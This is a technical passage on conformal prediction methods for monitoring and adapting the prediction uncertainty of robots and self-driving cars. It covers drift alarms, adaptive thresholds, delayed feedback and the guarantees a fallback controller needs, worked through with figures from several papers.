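The martingale detects a shift three to five times as fast as the miss-rate test when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited. With Shiryaev–Roberts, the advantage is smaller and disappears on the bicycle data. Even the fastest method took about 100 cases to raise an alarm, and if each case is a drive, all of those drives would happen under a guarantee that no longer holds.

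To find the cause of an alarm, WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If both martingales raise an alarm, the diagnosis is a change in inputs too large for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the diagnosis is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. This method worked on average in the tests, but it can mislead when both changes happen together, because a large change in inputs can trigger both alarms whether or not the relation has also changed. The second martingale may also miss a change in inputs. Neither martingale measures harm, which depends on what the car does with its predictions.

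The theory behind WATCH also limits what it can monitor. Earlier versions of the paper claimed independent p-values for a much wider class of data, until Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem lets each new observation depend on which values came before, but not on their order. On the calm or crowded street, each step depends on the one before it, so the theorem does not apply to successive steps, though it does apply to separate rollouts with independent resets. The false-alarm limit is only approximate in practice, because WATCH has to estimate its weights.

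After an alarm, the engineer can discard the old scores and recalibrate on rollouts recorded since. The new calibration set should exclude the rollouts that triggered the alarm, because their unusual scores determined when the set begins.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the engineer can let the threshold respond to every miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate α fixed but change the level α_t at which they compute the threshold:

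α_next = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the tube missed at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next tube. A covered step raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine covered steps cancel one miss. The tube is infinite if α_t falls below 0 and empty if α_t rises above 1.

The method has a guarantee that needs no exchangeability:

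1. Adding up the updates over T steps gives a final level of α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses), where α₁ is the starting level.
2. The level can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Below 0, the infinite tube cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the empty tube always misses, so the level falls.
3. The realized miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, this bound is 0.905/(0.005T), which is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

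These figures are larger than they need to be for safety, because they also cover the case of too few misses. The level cannot fall below −γ, so the number of misses is at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 10% of the steps plus 21. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is therefore at most 12.1%, compared with 28.1% under the two-sided bound.

The proof uses only arithmetic, so it holds for every possible sequence of scores, including scores from pedestrians who react to the tube or deliberately try to leave it. It also holds despite the feedback between threshold and policy that made one-time calibration fail for the robot at the wall. However, the guarantee covers only the average over all steps so far.

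In tests, the method did much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices and compared an adaptive level (γ = 0.005) with a fixed one. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage fell sharply with the fixed level during the 2008 financial crisis but stayed near 90% with the adaptive level, averaged over two-year windows. They also predicted county results on the night of the 2020 US election, taking the counties by time zone from east to west. Coverage dropped whenever the time zone changed under fixed calibration, but not under the adaptive version.

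### Why a long-run average does not certify the next episode

An infinite tube counts as a success in the proof. Suppose conditions deteriorate so much that every finite tube misses. The level then settles near 0, where each miss is followed by about nine infinite tubes and then another miss. The long-run miss rate is exactly 10%, as guaranteed, even though all the tubes that a planner could use are wrong.

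Misses can also occur in long runs. Starting from a level of 0.1, the tube can miss 23 times in a row before it becomes infinite, which takes about 11 seconds at two steps per second. The run can be longer after an easy stretch. If the threshold comes from an old log and the tube covers 1,000 steps in a row, the level climbs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the tube now uses the 40th percentile of the old scores. When the car then reaches a crowded square, the tube can miss 134 times in a row before it becomes infinite. The miss rate is then 100% in the square but 11.8% over the whole drive, which is within the bound.

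A larger step size shortens such spells but makes the tube unstable. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make the tube infinite for at least seven steps. The guarantee also improves, as the number of extra misses drops from 21 to 3, but a better bound does not necessarily mean a more useful tube.

Gibbs and Candès also studied coverage at a single step, assuming that a hidden state of the environment changes at random and that the method has been running for a long time. Their bound depends on how fast the best level moves. Even if the level moves by only 0.0001 per step on average and the engineer chooses γ optimally, the bound allows a typical deviation of 12 percentage points. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they removed the assumption about the hidden state and the need to know the size of the shift. But deriving single-step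 coverage from the new bound still requires the score distribution to be sufficiently smooth.

### Adjusting decisions instead of tubes

A tube has to widen after any wrong prediction, even if the pedestrian was nowhere near the robot. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the robot's caution directly. A number λ sets how aggressively the robot behaves, and after each step it changes by

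λ_next = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t),

where ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. In this case no setting is automatically safe, as an infinite tube was for coverage. The method therefore needs the robot's decisions to be *eventually safe*: there must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the surroundings do. The K steps allow for the time it takes to brake or turn.

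Under this assumption, λ can never fall more than Kη below λ_safe, and the same bookkeeping as before shows that the average loss after t steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts 1 above λ_safe, η is 0.05 and K is 10, the total loss under the theorem can exceed its allowance by up to 30, which means up to 30 extra collisions if each counts as a loss of 1.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the idea on an overhead video of pedestrians on a campus, taken from the Stanford Drone Dataset. A simulated robot had to cross the scene while aiming to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. They compared this approach with a planner that avoids tubes from adaptive conformal inference.

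| Planner | Time to goal | Smallest distance to a person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive tubes, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 s | 0.08 to 0.80 m | Yes, at all three |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | 1.12 to 1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrives | 2.27 m | No |

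At η = 50, the robot's average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the 2-metre target, but it still collided with someone. In some of the collisions with adaptive tubes, the tubes filled all the free space, so the robot stood still and pedestrians walked into it. Real pedestrians might have gone around it, but the ones in a recorded video cannot react. One scene with one start and one goal is also too little evidence to show which step size would be safe elsewhere.

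Long-run averages suit another of their examples better, in which a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and the controller adjusts the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. A dropped item costs the factory little, and the total number of failures matters most. In 1,000 simulations, the average failure rate never exceeded 5%.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version whose guarantee covers the next episode. It sets λ once, using exchangeable recorded cases, so that their average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. For n = 99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 9/99, the same nine misses that the split conformal rule allows. The loss must be known for every possible λ on every recorded case, and it must never fall as λ rises. Conformal policy control, by Prinster and colleagues, is an alternative when the loss has no such adjustable parameter.

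### Policies that react to their own uncertainty

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Huang, Sharma and colleagues feed the current threshold to the policy. In their simplest version, a car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one when the predicted danger plus the threshold exceeds a limit. The threshold rises after a miss and falls slightly after a covered step. If the step size is a tenth of the largest possible score and the threshold starts and stays in its normal range, any stretch of W steps has at most 11 more misses than the target miss rate allows.

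They also make an "eventually safe" assumption, but about predictions. If the threshold stays high for K steps, the policy must bring the system into a situation where misses are rarer than α. A robot might do this by slowing down, which makes its surroundings easier to predict. The resulting guarantee limits prediction errors but does not directly limit collisions.

Huang and colleagues show the difference in a highway simulation, where a rollout ends after 40 seconds or at the first collision. They trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds.

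| Permitted speed | Fast policy | Switching policy | Policy that learned to use the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m/s | 33.6 s | 38.7 s | 32.2 s |
| 20 to 40 m/s | 19.4 s | 37.8 s | 25.0 s |
| 20 to 50 m/s | 13.3 s | 34.9 s | 20.1 s |

Switching helps a lot, but an average duration of 34.9 seconds means that at least 13% of the rollouts ended in a collision. The cautious policy could not drive slower than 20 metres per second, so it could not stop. The policy that learned to use the threshold did worse, probably because its training included only small thresholds. On a real four-legged robot that slowed down when it predicted that its camera would lose track of its position, switching reduced the tracking error in most tests, but usually made the run slightly longer.

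*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to robots that plan with a learned world model. The method measures the error between the state the model predicted and the state the robot infers from its next camera images. An adaptive threshold on this error defines a region around the next prediction, and the robot bases its decision on the most dangerous state in that region. If that state looks too dangerous, a safety policy takes over.

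The choice of score affected the outcome in a simulation where a car hit a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as expected. ACoFi, a method from April 2026, adapts to inconsistencies within the robot's learned estimate of safety. Its score stayed at zero for several steps because the estimate was consistent with the same wrong model, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's score is an error computed from observation, so it rose immediately, and the car turned away in time.

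They also tested a robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four methods in three conditions, for 480 runs. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the best competing method prevented half as many failures as theirs. The recorded actions did not adapt after an intervention, so these runs do not show whether the robot could have finished its task.

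Cao and Bansal cap the size of the region, since an infinite one would be useless. They set the cap from 30 calibration trajectories, so the method again assumes exchangeability. With the hardware test's settings, their theorem implies a 75% probability that the error exceeds the region in at most 56% of steps over ten seconds. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and that interventions can themselves make new trajectories differ from the calibration ones.

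### Late and missing feedback

All these updates depend on feedback about whether the last tube missed. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem, and Huang and colleagues assume that the robot can check its predictions after a short time. A short, fixed delay is manageable. If each outcome arrives d steps late, up to d further misses can still be unreported when the tube becomes infinite. By the same calculation as before, the limit on extra misses then rises by about 0.9 per step of delay. For predictions made twice per second and five seconds ahead, it rises from 21 to 30. If the outcomes arrive only at the end of the day, nothing limits the misses during that day.

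Outcomes can also be missing because someone prevented them. Suppose a safety driver brakes in 8 of 100 rollouts, 6 of which would have ended in a miss, and the other 92 include 4 misses. Without braking, the miss rate would be 10%. Dropping the interventions gives 4.3%, and counting them as successes gives 4%. In either case, the driver's successful interventions would cause an adaptive threshold to shrink, which would make the driver's job harder.

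Counting every intervention as a miss gives a conservative miss rate of 12%. The long-run bound still limits the real misses, as long as an infinite tube never counts as a miss. But if wider tubes cause more interventions, each intervention widens the tube further, until the robot hardly moves. Where a mistake would do little harm, as with a bank's small loans, the engineer can randomly let through one in ten of the cases that would normally trigger an intervention and count each of them ten times. A car cannot do this when a collision is likely.

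If a miss means irreversible harm, a method that adjusts only after misses adjusts too late. Setting a very low target does not prevent the first miss. With α = 0.001 and γ = 0.005, a single miss also makes the tube infinite for about 800 steps, or nearly seven minutes, during which the car can do little except use its fallback. The engineer can instead monitor harmless warning signs, such as prediction errors or near misses, but needs separate evidence that these signs appear early enough before harm.

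### What the fallback controller must guarantee

An infinite tube means only that the planner has no usable bound. The system's safety at that moment depends on the fallback controller, and none of the long-run bounds guarantees it.

The fallback has to be able to reach safety from every state in which it may take over. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, or 15 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. With that delay, a monitor that hands over when the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead does so too late, however accurate it is. The fallback also has to keep the system safe until help arrives or normal operation resumes, which standing still did not do for the robot in the campus video.

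The fallback must also work in the conditions that caused the handover. If a dirty camera triggers the alarm, a fallback that steers by the same camera is of little use. Cao and Bansal's safety policy has a similar weakness, because they trained it inside the world model whose errors it is meant to guard against.

Engineers can freeze a fallback that does not depend on the adaptive threshold and test it like any other fixed policy. If handovers happen in 5% of rollouts and the fallback fails in at most 2% of them, failed handovers affect at most 0.1% of all rollouts. Certifying the 2% bound with 95% confidence takes 149 independent fallback tests without a failure, compared with 2,995 complete rollouts to certify the 0.1% bound directly. This calculation leaves out harm that occurs without a handover, which needs its own bound. The tests also have to start from the states in which handovers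 occur. An adaptive threshold keeps changing those states, so engineers should test the fallback from the most difficult ones the monitor allows.
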